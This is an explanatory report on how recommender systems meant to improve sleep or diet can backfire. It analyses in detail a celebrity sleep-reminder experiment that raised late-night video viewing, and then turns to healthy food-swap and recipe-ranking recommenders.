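# Unintended harms from recommender systems built to support wellbeing and healthy choices

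## How a recommender system with a good aim can do harm

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts, groceries or advice, for a particular user. Most large recommenders exist to keep people watching, reading or buying, but some operators have built or altered theirs to do users good, for instance by helping them get to bed earlier or eat better. These efforts sometimes fail, and a few seem to have made things worse. Luo, Yao and Zhang found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) that clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep raised late-night use by 14.75% on one of China's largest short-video platforms.

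### How a feed gets its order

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that outsiders know a lot about how recommenders work, even though companies keep many details private. Most large recommenders go through the same steps.

A platform may hold billions of items, too many to assess carefully every time someone opens an app, so a fast, crude filter first picks out candidates. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual number at a few hundred to a few thousand. X, formerly Twitter, gathers roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user follows, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). The platform in the sleep experiment keeps several million.

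For each candidate, a statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, replying to, sharing or hiding it. The model bases these estimates on the past behaviour of the user and of similar people. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes this as actuarial reasoning. What a person sees depends largely on what similar people have responded to, much as a driver's insurance premium depends on the records of similar drivers. Recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting and sharing is called engagement.

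Next the system combines the predictions into one ranking score per item. Normally it multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results, and the user sees the items that score highest. Twitter's weights in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the system is ranking a recipe and a jibe at a politician. The model predicts that the recipe has a 1% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 30% of a like. For the jibe, the figures are 3%, 1% and 4%.

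- Recipe: (0.01 × 13.5) + (0.02 × 1.0) + (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.305
- Jibe: (0.03 × 13.5) + (0.01 × 1.0) + (0.04 × 0.5) = 0.435

The jibe ranks first, even though the user is far more likely to like the recipe. If the reply weight is lowered to 5.0, its value in the weights X published in August 2026, and the other two weights stay the same, the recipe scores 0.22 and the jibe 0.18. The recipe now ranks first, although the user and the posts haven't changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* describes the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

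Real formulas have more terms than this. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that Twitter's formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet", and that platforms often adjust their weights. Many systems finish by comparing the top items with one another, so that the feed doesn't fill with ten versions of the same thing. An operator who wants the feed to do some good can step in at any of these stages. The sleep campaign added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips.

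Recommendations shape users' behaviour, and that behaviour becomes training data for later recommendations, creating a feedback loop. As a result, the system learns mainly about what it already shows. If a kind of video rarely appears in someone's feed, the system collects little evidence on whether that person would want it. Even a temporary change to the feed therefore changes what the system learns.

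### Measuring the wrong thing

Server logs record taps and time spent, but not whether anyone slept well or felt less lonely. An operator who wants to improve sleep or reduce loneliness therefore has to pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as the number of comments as a measure of meaningful contact. Stray and colleagues think most metrics are proxies, and they use reading time to show how one can mislead. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats time on a page as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

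The gap between a measure and its aim tends to widen once the measure becomes a target. When pupils' test scores have consequences, teachers begin to teach to the test, and the scores come to mean something different. This is Goodhart's law, and a ranking formula puts the same kind of pressure on whatever it counts. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study finding that X's main feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

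Operators can also survey users about their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want as opposed to what their behaviour suggests. But surveys reach only a small fraction of users, whereas everyone who opens the app produces behavioural data. That difference in quantity is probably a large part of why most systems are built around engagement, including ones whose operators would prefer a different aim.

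### What counts as a good aim

A benevolent goal is a stated aim of improving users' health, wellbeing or decisions. The definition does not require the aim to be wholly sincere, because operators nearly always have other motives. For example, the sleep campaign was publicly a social-responsibility initiative, but inside the company it was also a chance to run a large controlled experiment on the ranking system. The platform also had a commercial reason to worry about tired users, who might eventually stop using the app. At the same time, its income from advertising, virtual gifts and sales commissions depended on people using the app more.

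Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, use a narrower definition. They consider a recommender "for good" when social benefit is part of its main purpose, even if it also makes money. A platform that merely tones down hateful posts to limit the damage caused by its own ranking doesn't qualify. This distinction is sensible for setting a research agenda but matters less for studying harm, because a feed altered to hurt people less can misfire in the same ways as one designed from the start to help them.

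Recommenders meant to help people can also use the same techniques as those meant to sell. A nudge is a small change in how a screen or a shop presents options that steers people without taking any option away. By the original definition, a nudge benefits the person it steers, but Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, note that airline websites use the same techniques to sell extras customers don't need. They also describe a basic tension in benevolent recommenders, which have to balance what users will probably like against what the designers think users should explore. For example, a recipe site may have data showing that a user loves fried food and still highlight a healthier dish further down the list.

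Calorie-counting apps that set a daily target and chatbots that give advice are borderline cases because they don't rank a feed. They are included here because they select, from many options, what to tell a particular person about their health. Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2024), in *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging*, use the term health recommender system similarly broadly, covering nutrition trackers that guide users towards a better diet and virtual assistants that suggest when to see a doctor. They write that, in practice, most of these systems run on fixed rules written in advance. Such a system may have no ranking score or feedback loop, which removes some routes to harm, but it can still give bad advice. Tiribelli and Calvaresi point out that many such systems rely on what users report about themselves, which may be too favourable, and can then push people past what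 is safe for them. They also warn of hidden promotion, where advice that looks medical favours particular brands.

### Where harm can enter

There are five main openings.

- The proxy may come apart from the goal, so that the system gets better at producing the number and worse at helping the user.
- The system may learn from the data its own intervention generates, and carry on recommending whatever people responded to after the intervention has ended.
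- An average benefit may hide a vulnerable group for whom the same recommendations do damage.
- A gain on one goal may come at the expense of another.
- People who make content may change what they produce to suit the new ranking.

Vulnerable users raise an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. Stray and colleagues imagine a system that can infer that a user has an eating disorder, when research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. If the user asks for dieting videos, the system must choose between respecting the user's control over the feed and protecting the user's health. Inferring the disorder also intrudes on the user's privacy.

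Companies have a routine defence against trading one goal for another. Before launching a change, a team will often require that it lower no other important metric by more than a set amount. Afterwards, the team may add "guardrails", limits that stop later changes from undoing the improvement. These checks only catch side effects that someone thought to measure, so they will detect a drop in daily visits but not a rise in guilt about food, unless someone is asking users about it.

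### Kinds of harm

Recommenders with a benevolent goal mostly try to change behaviour, and health researchers have long experience of behaviour-change programmes that went wrong. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of harm that are also relevant to recommenders. A rebound effect occurs when the behaviour an intervention was meant to improve gets worse. Risk compensation occurs when one behaviour improves and another then worsens. Stigma occurs when people feel that the intervention has singled them out or marked them as a problem.

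In an imaginary trial, doctors ask risky drinkers over 65 to give up alcohol for a month. If participants then drink more than before, that is a rebound effect. If they stay off alcohol but take to junk food or online games, that is risk compensation. One kind of harm can also lead to another, as when participants who can't manage the month feel ashamed, which may drive them back to drinking.

Some Welsh pupils aged 12 to 14, whose schools had picked them for a course in social and emotional skills, believed their teachers "hated them more" for choosing them. For others, being picked raised their standing among their friends, which could make them less willing to take part. In a review of 83 studies of meditation, 55 reported at least one adverse event, most commonly anxiety or depression. The overall rate was 8.3% of participants, but it was 3.7% in experiments and 33.2% in observational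 studies, so the figure depends heavily on the type of study.

Papaioannou and colleagues count something as a harm if the intervention plausibly caused it and it is of concern to the participant or another relevant person, such as a relative. They admit that the second condition is subjective, but it usefully separates harms from side effects in general. A side effect is any change the system causes that its designers did not aim for, and it is a harm only if it leaves someone worse off.

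### Reading the experiments

The best way to find out what a recommender causes is to run a randomised experiment. The operator randomly assigns some users to the new version and keeps the rest, the control group, on the old one. If the groups are large, they should be alike in every other respect, so a later difference too big to be due to chance must come from the change.

Some people assigned to the new version never encounter it, and some in the control group do. In the sleep experiment, 18.48% of the treated group had a reminder clip in their feeds, as did 2.26% of the control group. Comparing people who saw a clip with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who are scrolling at three in the morning differ from people who are asleep, and the comparison would attribute that difference to the clip. Researchers therefore usually start with the intent-to-treat effect, which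 is the average difference between everyone assigned to the intervention and everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they received it. This average dilutes the clip's effect because most of the treated group never saw one. Assignment raised the share of people who saw a clip by about 16 percentage points, so an intent-to-treat effect of one extra minute a day would imply about six minutes for each person who saw a clip because of the assignment, provided the assignment had no effect on anyone else.

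Many studies express their effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. On a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Stray and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and linked social media use to a fall of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation in self-rated mental health. This is a small fall, which would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 47th or 48th percentile. But an average fall of 5% of a standard deviation could mean that everyone's score fell very slightly, or that one person in twenty fell by a whole standard deviation while the others didn't change.

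A harmful recommender system leaves users worse off than they would have been without it, while an ineffective one leaves them about the same and perhaps wastes their time. Establishing harm requires a control group. Some elderly drinkers will be hospitalized during any trial, for example, so hospitalizations point to the intervention as the cause only if the rate is higher among those who received it.

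Finally, a change in behaviour does not necessarily reduce welfare. Luo and colleagues argue that viewing rose partly because the campaign revealed that people wanted more celebrity videos than the feed had been showing them. If so, some of the extra use may reflect a feed that suits people better. But people often watch things they would rather not have watched, and Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users who could set limits on their future screen time went on to use social media less, which suggests a problem of self-control. Neither argument establishes whether a particular viewer was better or worse off. More hours in an app at night is a side effect of a sleep campaign either way, but calling it a harm requires evidence about the viewers' sleep or how they felt the next day.

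## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities tell its users to go to bed. In clips mostly under 30 seconds long, they talked to the viewer like a friend and said that it was late. The 16 men and 12 women were aged 23 to 52, and most were actors or singers. Their followings on the platform ranged from about 100,000 to more than 10 million. The platform ranked the clips slightly higher for some users but not for others, and Luo and colleagues compared the two groups over nine weeks.

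### One clip per person

The app opens on a full-screen video that plays automatically, and a swipe brings up the next one. Each day, a typical user receives about 400 videos, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends roughly 1.8 hours in the app.

Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the ranking score of any reminder clip for users in the treatment group. Users saw a clip only if the bonus lifted it into the top 10 to 20 candidates, where it replaced another video. Once a reminder had appeared in someone's feed, the platform switched off the bonus for that person, so nobody received more than one boosted clip.

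Luo and colleagues put this disturbance at about 0.25% of a treated user's daily recommendations, or one video in 400. That is right for the day the clip appeared, but over the whole campaign, from 29 April to 6 May, it was closer to one in 3,200.

A random tenth of the platform's registered users formed the treatment group, and everyone else formed the control group. The researchers then drew 100,000 people from each group who had been active on the first day. In the week before the campaign, the two samples were nearly identical in gender, city type, phone price and time spent in the app, both overall and at night.

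### Viewing during and after the campaign

A reminder reached 18.48% of the treatment group and, through the ordinary ranking, 2.26% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use (time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m.) was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The increase in total use shows that people weren't just moving their daytime viewing into the night.

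For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day in the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes, which is a large effect by industry standards. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of a new recommender on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users. The new system raised time in the app by 0.54% on the main feed and by 1.24% on a lighter version of the app, and the company's engineers regard a change of 0.1% as statistically significant. *SWIM* (2026) tested a new method of choosing between candidate feeds on the same app, and it raised time in the app by 0.351%. Surprisingly, a single clip that four fifths of the treatment group never received had a larger measured effect than a new recommender. The finding could still be right, but such a large effect from such a small change deserves more checking than usual.

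After the campaign, the effect shrank quickly at first and then slowly. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week afterwards. The table shows the difference between the groups in selected weeks, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors that Luo and colleagues report.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) | +2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) |
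| 2 weeks after | +6.1% (4.3 to 8.0) | +0.8% (−0.1 to 1.7) |
| 4 weeks after | +4.9% (3.2 to 6.7) | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.9) |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) | +0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) |

The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from the headline ones because they come from a different analysis, with one row of data per person per week. The headline analysis has one row per person per day, or 1.6 million rows from 200,000 people, and its standard errors treat those rows as independent. But someone who watches a lot on Monday usually watches a lot on Tuesday too, so eight days from one person carry much less information than one day from each of eight people. The weekly analysis avoids this problem, and its effect on total use is less than five times its standard error, compared with about 13 times in the daily analysis. For late-night use, the ratio drops from 36 to 15.

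Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either effect in the campaign week or the lasting rise in late-night use. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is much weaker. That rise is not significant at the usual 5% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign, is barely significant in the other three, and then disappears. An evaluation that ended on 6 May would have covered none of this decline.

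Luo and colleagues also ran placebo tests, checking for an effect where there shouldn't be one. About a third of the sample, 68,520 people, never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, so the bonus never applied to them. Among these people, 1.87% of treated users and 1.78% of control users saw a reminder, and the two groups had almost the same total use. This confirms that the platform applied the bonus where it meant to, but it can't show why treated users outside this group watched more.

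A variant of this test covers only people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among those who did use it at night during the campaign, late-night use was about 2.4% lower in the treatment group than in the control group. The difference is only marginally significant, and these people used the app little at night anyway. Still, it is the only hint in the data that the reminders worked as intended for anyone.

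The last placebo test uses live streams, which the bonus did not affect because they are not part of the short-video ranking. Luo and colleagues found no change in live viewing and take this as evidence that users hadn't simply grown fonder of the platform. The test is weaker than it looks, because the confidence interval includes a rise in live viewing as large as the rise in total use. In the weekly analysis, the estimate for live viewing in the campaign week is +0.5%, with an interval from about −2% to +3%.

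### The effect on the people the clips reached

The figures so far are intent-to-treat effects, diluted by the many people who never saw a reminder. The local average treatment effect is the effect on those who saw one because of the bonus. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as the effect of assignment on the outcome divided by the effect of assignment on exposure. Assignment raised late-night use by 0.0574 standard deviations and the share of people who saw a reminder by 0.1622.

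0.0574 ÷ 0.1622 = 0.354 standard deviations

The calculation assumes that assignment affects the outcome only by changing who receives the treatment, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction (*Design-Based Estimation and Central Limit Theorems for Local Average Treatment Effects*, 2024). This seems reasonable here because the bonus was the only thing the platform did differently for the treatment group, and users in that group who were never online at night behaved like the control group.

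For total use, the same division gives a rise of 13.51%, or roughly a quarter of an hour a day if the sample's average was about 1.8 hours. Luo and colleagues report a 92.85% rise in late-night use, which they get by dividing 0.354 by 0.3813, the estimated late-night use of the average person in the sample if nobody had seen a clip. That average includes the third of the sample who were never online at night and so could not have received a boosted clip. The percentage therefore doesn't show that one clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people who could receive one.

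Leaving them out raises the average for everyone else to about 0.58, and the effect falls to 61%. That is probably still too high, because the people the bonus reached were probably heavier night-time users than most. The bonus has more chances to work on someone who opens the app every night than on someone who opens it once. In the extreme case, where the people it reached accounted for all the late-night viewing in the sample, the effect would be about 15%. The true percentage is probably between 15% and 61%, and the published data don't allow a more precise estimate. The absolute effect of 0.354 standard deviations doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

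### How a reminder could retrain a feed

Luo and colleagues begin their explanation with the system before the campaign. Suppose it underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos. It then shows few of them and gets little feedback that would correct the mistake. Changing a recommendation policy takes resources, for example to retrain the system, so the platform keeps the old policy unless the evidence for a new one is strong enough. They call the range where the evidence is too weak the "inaction zone".

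The campaign then showed a celebrity to people who would otherwise not have seen one. Engineers use the term "exploration" for a recommender deliberately showing items whose appeal is uncertain to learn from the response. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the key to breaking that feedback loop. Here, the exploration was a by-product of a public-spirited campaign, so Luo and colleagues call it "forced exploration".

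Some viewers evidently liked what they saw, and their responses went into the training data. On this account, the evidence was now strong enough to move the system out of the inaction zone. It adopted a policy closer to people's tastes and kept it after the bonus ended on 6 May. The feed had become more appealing, so people watched more. Luo and colleagues call this an "algorithmic nudge reversal", because the system's own learning caused a nudge meant to reduce viewing to increase it.

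Their Appendix A turns this into a small mathematical model. A group of similar users has a true appetite for celebrity content, θ, between 0 and 1. The platform gives such content a share λ of the feed. The quality of the match is

A = 1 − (θ − λ)²

which reaches its maximum of 1 when the share equals the appetite. Viewing rises with the quality of the match, with constant or diminishing returns.

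The platform doesn't know θ. It has an estimate, *m*₀, and sets λ equal to it. During the campaign the bonus raises the share above *m*₀. The platform then observes what people do and forms a new estimate, which is a weighted average of the old one and the truth:

*m*₂ = (1 − ω)*m*₀ + ωθ

The weight ω depends on how informative the new data are compared with the platform's confidence in its old estimate. The model assumes that campaign data are more informative than routine data. The platform adopts the new estimate only if it expects the gain in viewing to exceed a fixed cost, K, so the estimate has to move by more than some threshold.

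One of the paper's examples has a true appetite of 0.9, an initial estimate of 0.5, and viewing equal to the quality of the match. Suppose also that K is 0.01, which makes the threshold 0.1. If routine data have a weight of 0.1, the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.54, and the platform leaves the feed unchanged. If campaign data have a weight of 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.7, and the platform changes the feed. Viewing then rises from 0.84 to 0.96, but viewing of everything other than celebrity content falls from 0.42 to about 0.29, because its share of the feed drops from 50% to 30%. The model predicts that viewing of some kinds of video will fall even as total viewing rises, and that feeds will change most for users whose tastes the system had misjudged most.

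The model shows that the story is coherent, but much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions, in particular that the system was showing too little celebrity content and that the campaign's data were unusually informative. The inaction zone is the least convincing part. Su and colleagues, who work at Google, write that most industrial recommendation models train continuously on large sets of logs, and that companies release updated versions daily or several times a day. It isn't obvious what waiting for enough evidence would mean in such a system, and Luo and colleagues say that K does not stand for a literal engineering cost. The rest of the explanation could hold without the inaction zone, because a system that updates every day will still learn very little about videos it never shows.

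### What changed in the feed

The best evidence for the explanation is that the feed changed in ways unrelated to sleep. Luo and colleagues sorted videos into 38 categories and compared each category's share of the two groups' feeds. The share of games was 3.85% higher in the treatment group during the campaign and 3.89% higher over the following eight weeks. The shares of anime, astrology and sport were also higher, while those of books, cars and civic news were lower. The gains went mainly to categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in fans' feeds before the campaign, a much stronger relationship than chance would produce (p < 0.001).

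These increases are relative to small shares of the feed, however. A rise of 3.85% takes games from 3.92% of the feed to 4.07%. In total, a little under half a percentage point of the feed moved from one category to another, or fewer than one video in 200. Celebrity entertainment went from 2.03% to about 2.06%. It gained less than games, anime or astrology, and lost more than half of that gain over the next eight weeks.

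These small shifts in category can't account for much of the rise in viewing on their own. Multiplying each category's change in share by the proportion of its videos that people normally play gives a total close to zero. People play about 20% of the games videos they are shown and 41% of the civic news, so a feed with more games and less civic news should, if anything, get slightly fewer plays. This calculation uses average tastes, though, and the people who got more games may well like them more than most people do.

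The appendix model also supports the direction of the effect but not its size. In the model, the returns to a better match never increase, so improving a match of quality A until it is perfect can multiply viewing by at most 1/A. A 2.18% rise therefore requires an initial match no better than 0.979, with the celebrity share people wanted and the share they got at least 14.6 percentage points apart. The feed would then have had to close the whole gap, but its celebrity share moved by only 0.03 points, or about 0.2 points if all of the change fell on the people the bonus reached. Luo and colleagues present the model as a simplification and define λ loosely, as the "effective intensity" of celebrity content, so it would be unfair to treat the model as a forecast.

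Their answer to the problem of size is that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category. They split the number of videos people played into two parts:

played = recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate, the proportion of recommended videos that people play, rose in nearly every category, typically by around 1%. Better matching seems to keep people watching. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid some participants to turn off personalisation for four weeks, and those participants used the app significantly less afterwards.

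But a reaction to one celebrity clip seems unlikely to help a system choose better pet videos (conversion up 1.45%) or fitness videos (up 2.03%). The extra viewing may instead have partly caused the improved matching, because people who stay in the app longer produce more data that the system can use to choose better videos for them.

Something similar could explain the changes in category. The platform's scores take the time of day into account, and the analysis uses daily totals. If feeds at 3 a.m. contain more games and anime than feeds at noon, staying up later will raise the daily totals for those categories even if the system has learned nothing new. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation, arguing that habits would repeat old viewing patterns. But a new habit of going to bed later would change the mix of videos and could last for weeks. Comparing the two groups' feeds at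 the same hour of the night would provide strong evidence for or against this explanation.

The timing is also awkward for this explanation. In the model, the bonus raises viewing directly during the campaign, and the system's learning raises it afterwards. The direct part should be tiny, since it consists of one short clip. Yet the largest effect came in the campaign week, and the shift towards games was complete by then. The explanation therefore works only if the system learned within days. That is possible if it retrained every day, although the learning can't have been instantaneous. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), an analysis of TikTok users' data, found that recommendations don't reflect what a user has only just done. Daily figures from the campaign would help separate the two effects, because a direct reaction to the clip would appear the same night, while learning would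 appear only after the next update.

For their last piece of evidence on the feed, Luo and colleagues divided users into fifths by how much celebrity content they had been getting before the campaign. They expected the biggest changes in the middle, where the system had some evidence of users' interest but not enough to be sure of it. The celebrity share did rise most in the second- and third-highest fifths, by 1.13% and 1.71%, against 0.62% in the two lowest fifths and roughly nothing in the highest. None of these differences from the highest fifth is statistically significant, even with standard errors that are probably too small. The prediction was also flexible, because the idea of an under-supplied taste would have fitted at least as well if the largest rise had been among people who had been getting almost no celebrity content.

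### Celebrity clips as advertising

Another explanation is that the effect began without the recommender. A clip of a famous actor advertises famous actors, whatever the actor says in it. It may have made viewers want more celebrity videos and related entertainment, and advertising effects can last for weeks.

Luo and colleagues use the conversion rate to test whether the clips worked as advertisements. If they had, people should have become keener on celebrity-related videos in particular, and conversion should have risen most in those categories. But the rise in conversion was not significantly related to a category's closeness to celebrity content (p = 0.23), whereas the rise in recommendations was strongly related to it. The researchers conclude that the system changed what it offered, and that advertising alone can't explain the pattern.

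This is evidence against the simplest version of the advertising explanation. It is weaker evidence against a mixed version, in which the clip raises people's interest in celebrities and the recommender responds by showing them more celebrity videos. Recommendations would then shift towards celebrity-related categories, as they did. The conversion rate might not rise much, because the system would keep adding such videos until it had met the extra demand. The feed data look much the same whether the clip created or strengthened the interest, as in the mixed explanation, or the system discovered an interest people already had, as in the forced-exploration explanation.

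A broader possible explanation is that the clips made people warmer towards the platform as a whole. Luo and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out, but they argue against it, mainly because of the live-stream result and also because the intervention was tiny. The point about size is fair, but it also counts against their own explanation.

The control group received no boosted clip, so the experiment measures the combined effect of a celebrity's presence and a message about sleep. The message may have led some people to go to bed, while the celebrity kept a larger number awake. The researchers could have separated the two effects if the platform had also shown another group boosted reminders from unknown people, or boosted celebrity clips that didn't mention sleep.

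### When both groups train the same system

The treated and control users shared one recommender, so whatever it learned from the treatment group could also have changed the control group's feeds. That would make the difference between the groups smaller than the campaign's real effect, which is why Luo and colleagues describe their estimates as "conservative lower bounds".

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) discusses a field experiment that showed this problem on a large recommender. Treated users got more recently published content, and control users began to consume more of it too, although nobody had changed their algorithm. Li and colleagues also prove, for simplified recommenders, that sharing data can make an experiment favor the worse algorithm. This happens when one algorithm explores and the other never does. The one that never explores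 learns from the other's exploration, so it performs better in the test than it would on its own.

In the sleep experiment, the control group would benefit from the other group's exploration, so the bias probably runs in the direction Luo and colleagues say. Their lower bound is reasonable for this kind of interference. But it only bounds the size of the campaign's effect and doesn't rule out the other explanations for that effect.

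They also give reasons for thinking the interference was small: only a tenth of users were in the treatment group, the bonus changed very little of what those users saw, and each person's recommendations depend mainly on that person's own history. These points raise a problem for the mechanism. If the system had learned about celebrity content in the parts of the model that all users share, control users would have received the improved feed too, leaving little difference to measure. So the learning must have happened mostly in individual users' profiles, where the new evidence was at first one person's reaction to one clip, in a history that grows by about 120 watched videos a day. That reaction could have started a chain in which the system offered another celebrity video, the person watched it, and so on, but nobody has shown that this happened.

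### What the researchers could not see

Luo and colleagues could not inspect the recommender's internal workings. They inferred from its recommendations and from what people played that its estimate of users' tastes had changed. The company also did not disclose the size of the bonus, so outsiders cannot tell whether a smaller one would have had the same effect, or how strongly another platform would have to boost a clip to reproduce it.

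Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, ran a more direct test of learning on Facebook Watch, the company's video service. To find out whether it was worth showing people videos from unfamiliar creators, they divided users into four groups. Two of the groups got such videos, which made up about 6% of what they saw, and two did not. Within each pair, one group's recommender had trained on people's responses to the unfamiliar videos and the other's hadn't. Engagement fell by 0.53% when users were shown the videos but the recommender hadn't trained on the responses, and rose by 0.28% when it had trained on them but users weren't shown the videos. Doing both made no significant difference.

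The sleep experiment lacked the comparison it most needed, a group whose responses the platform kept out of training. If late-night use had risen just as much in such a group, retraining could not have been the cause. The sleep effect also looks surprisingly large next to the Facebook results. On Facebook, learning from exploration that filled 6% of some users' feeds produced a 0.28% gain, while one clip per person on the Chinese platform supposedly produced a gain more than seven times as large. This comparison isn't decisive, because the two services differ in many ways and Facebook's engineers were testing creators, not celebrities. But it suggests that either the Chinese platform had been badly misjudging its users or something besides retraining contributed to the increase.

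The experiment also didn't measure sleep. More time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. probably means less sleep for many people, but some users work nights, and others would have been awake anyway, using a different app. Research described by the Foster School of Business found that people who took up TikTok slept less, while heavy use of Netflix had no measurable effect on sleep. That makes sleep loss more plausible here, although taking up an app is a much bigger change than watching somewhat more on an app people already use.

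The sleep campaign increased the late-night viewing it was meant to reduce, but it is not known how many people it left more tired or whether any of them minded. Luo and colleagues list users' welfare among their open questions and suggest adding surveys to future experiments. Less viewing doesn't necessarily mean better wellbeing. In the Douyin experiment, a separate group agreed to stop using the app for four weeks, and their mental health got worse.

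## Recommending healthier groceries and recipes

Online grocers can suggest a healthier product when a shopper picks a less healthy one, and recipe and delivery apps can rank healthier meals higher. Either could backfire. Someone who accepts a low-fat yogurt may then feel free to add a cake. They may also pay more, enjoy the food less, or end up with a basket that is better for the heart but does more harm to the climate. Researchers have looked for most of these harms and found little sign of them, though they did find a small rise in feelings such as guilt and worry. However, most of the evidence comes from simulated shops.

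### How a swap works

A swap recommender offers to replace a product with a similar but healthier one. Kroger, the largest grocer in the US, runs one called OptUP.

The system first needs a health score for every product. Nutri-Score, a label used in several European countries, gives a food points for components such as sugar and salt and subtracts points for others such as fibre. The total runs from −15 for the healthiest foods to +40 for the least healthy, and the label converts it to a letter from A to E (Jansen, van Kleef and Van Loo, *The use of food swaps to encourage healthier online food choices*, 2021). Other scoring systems use only one measure, such as salt or energy per 100 g.

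A system that suggests healthier swaps needs a rule for which products count as similar. Forwood, Ahern and colleagues (2015), in *Offering within-category food swaps to reduce energy density of food purchases*, accepted only alternatives from the same supermarket shelf, within 10% of the original's weight and price, and with at least 100 kJ less energy per 100 g. One swap replaced an 800 g loaf of bread with another that had about 2,100 kJ less energy in total. Another replaced a 37 g bag of Maltesers with a 40 g Crunchie bar. The Crunchie has 8% less energy per 100 g but is 8% heavier, so both contain about 780 kJ. The swap improves the proxy, energy density, without reducing the energy the shopper buys.

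Shoppers can be offered a healthier swap when they select a product or at checkout. Forwood and colleagues expected people to be less attached to a product they had only just chosen, and the odds of accepting a swap were 22% higher at selection than at checkout. But a shopper who accepts a swap at selection still has time to compensate by choosing something less healthy later in the same trip.

### Adding health to a ranking score

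Recipe sites and delivery apps can reorder everything they show. Unless they do, their rankings are likely to favour unhealthy food, because the rankings are learned from what people order. Granado, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood*, describe a recommender for Latin America's largest delivery app. They judged it by conversion, the share of users who went on to order, which rose by 1.4% across the app but does not reflect how healthy the orders were.

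In *Beyond one-shot nudges*, Preiner, Peer and Lotan (2026) cite studies in which unhealthy items made up from 50% to more than 80% of what delivery platforms offered. The platforms also promoted unhealthy items more often than healthy ones. A system trained on popularity will then tend to show unhealthy dishes even more, through the same feedback loop that affects video feeds.

A designer can counter this by including healthiness in the ranking score. A simple version uses a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

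score = (1 − *w*) × predicted preference + *w* × healthiness

Suppose an app is ranking two pizzas. It predicts a 30% chance that the user will order the pepperoni pizza and a 20% chance for the vegetable one. On a healthiness scale from 0 to 1, the pepperoni pizza scores 0.4 and the vegetable pizza 0.7.

| Weight on health | Pepperoni | Vegetable | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Pepperoni |
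| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Pepperoni |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.35 | Vegetable |

The ranking changes at a weight of 0.25. If the app showed only its top pizza, then out of 100 such users, 30 would order the pepperoni but only 20 would order the vegetable. The formula doesn't account for what the other ten would do instead. They might cook at home or order fried chicken.

Newer systems tailor the healthiness term to each user. *MORL-A2C* (2026) builds on a recommender that rates how healthy a food is for each person using their past eating habits, clinical results and body measurements. *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (2026) estimates how much each food would change the user's score on the Healthy Eating Index, a US measure of how closely a diet follows official guidelines. Lentils could then rank higher for someone who rarely eats beans than for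 someone who eats them every day.

These systems depend on uncertain predictions. In *UMAMI* (2026), a benchmark for health-aware food recommenders, models scored between 0.505 and 0.582 at predicting which foods people prefer, even when they were given the correct identity of every food. Guessing would score 0.5. *UMAMI* also cautions that its tests with health data do not measure clinical outcomes.

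### Early swap trials

Forwood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,610 UK adults to shop in a simulated supermarket with or without offers to swap foods. Everyone had the same list of 12 foods and a guideline budget of £25. The four swap groups differed in when the offers came and whether the introduction presented them as agreed to by shoppers or imposed on them. Many people dropped out, and others had technical faults or didn't follow the list, so the analysis covers only 720 people.

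The shop offered swaps for about four products per person. Shoppers accepted roughly 23% of the swaps, a figure calculated from the acceptance rates for each type of food, and 47% of people accepted none. The whole basket's energy per 100 g was 24 kJ (about 2%) lower with swaps than without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 52 kJ to a rise of 4 kJ. Accepting every swap would have lowered energy per 100 g by 83 kJ.

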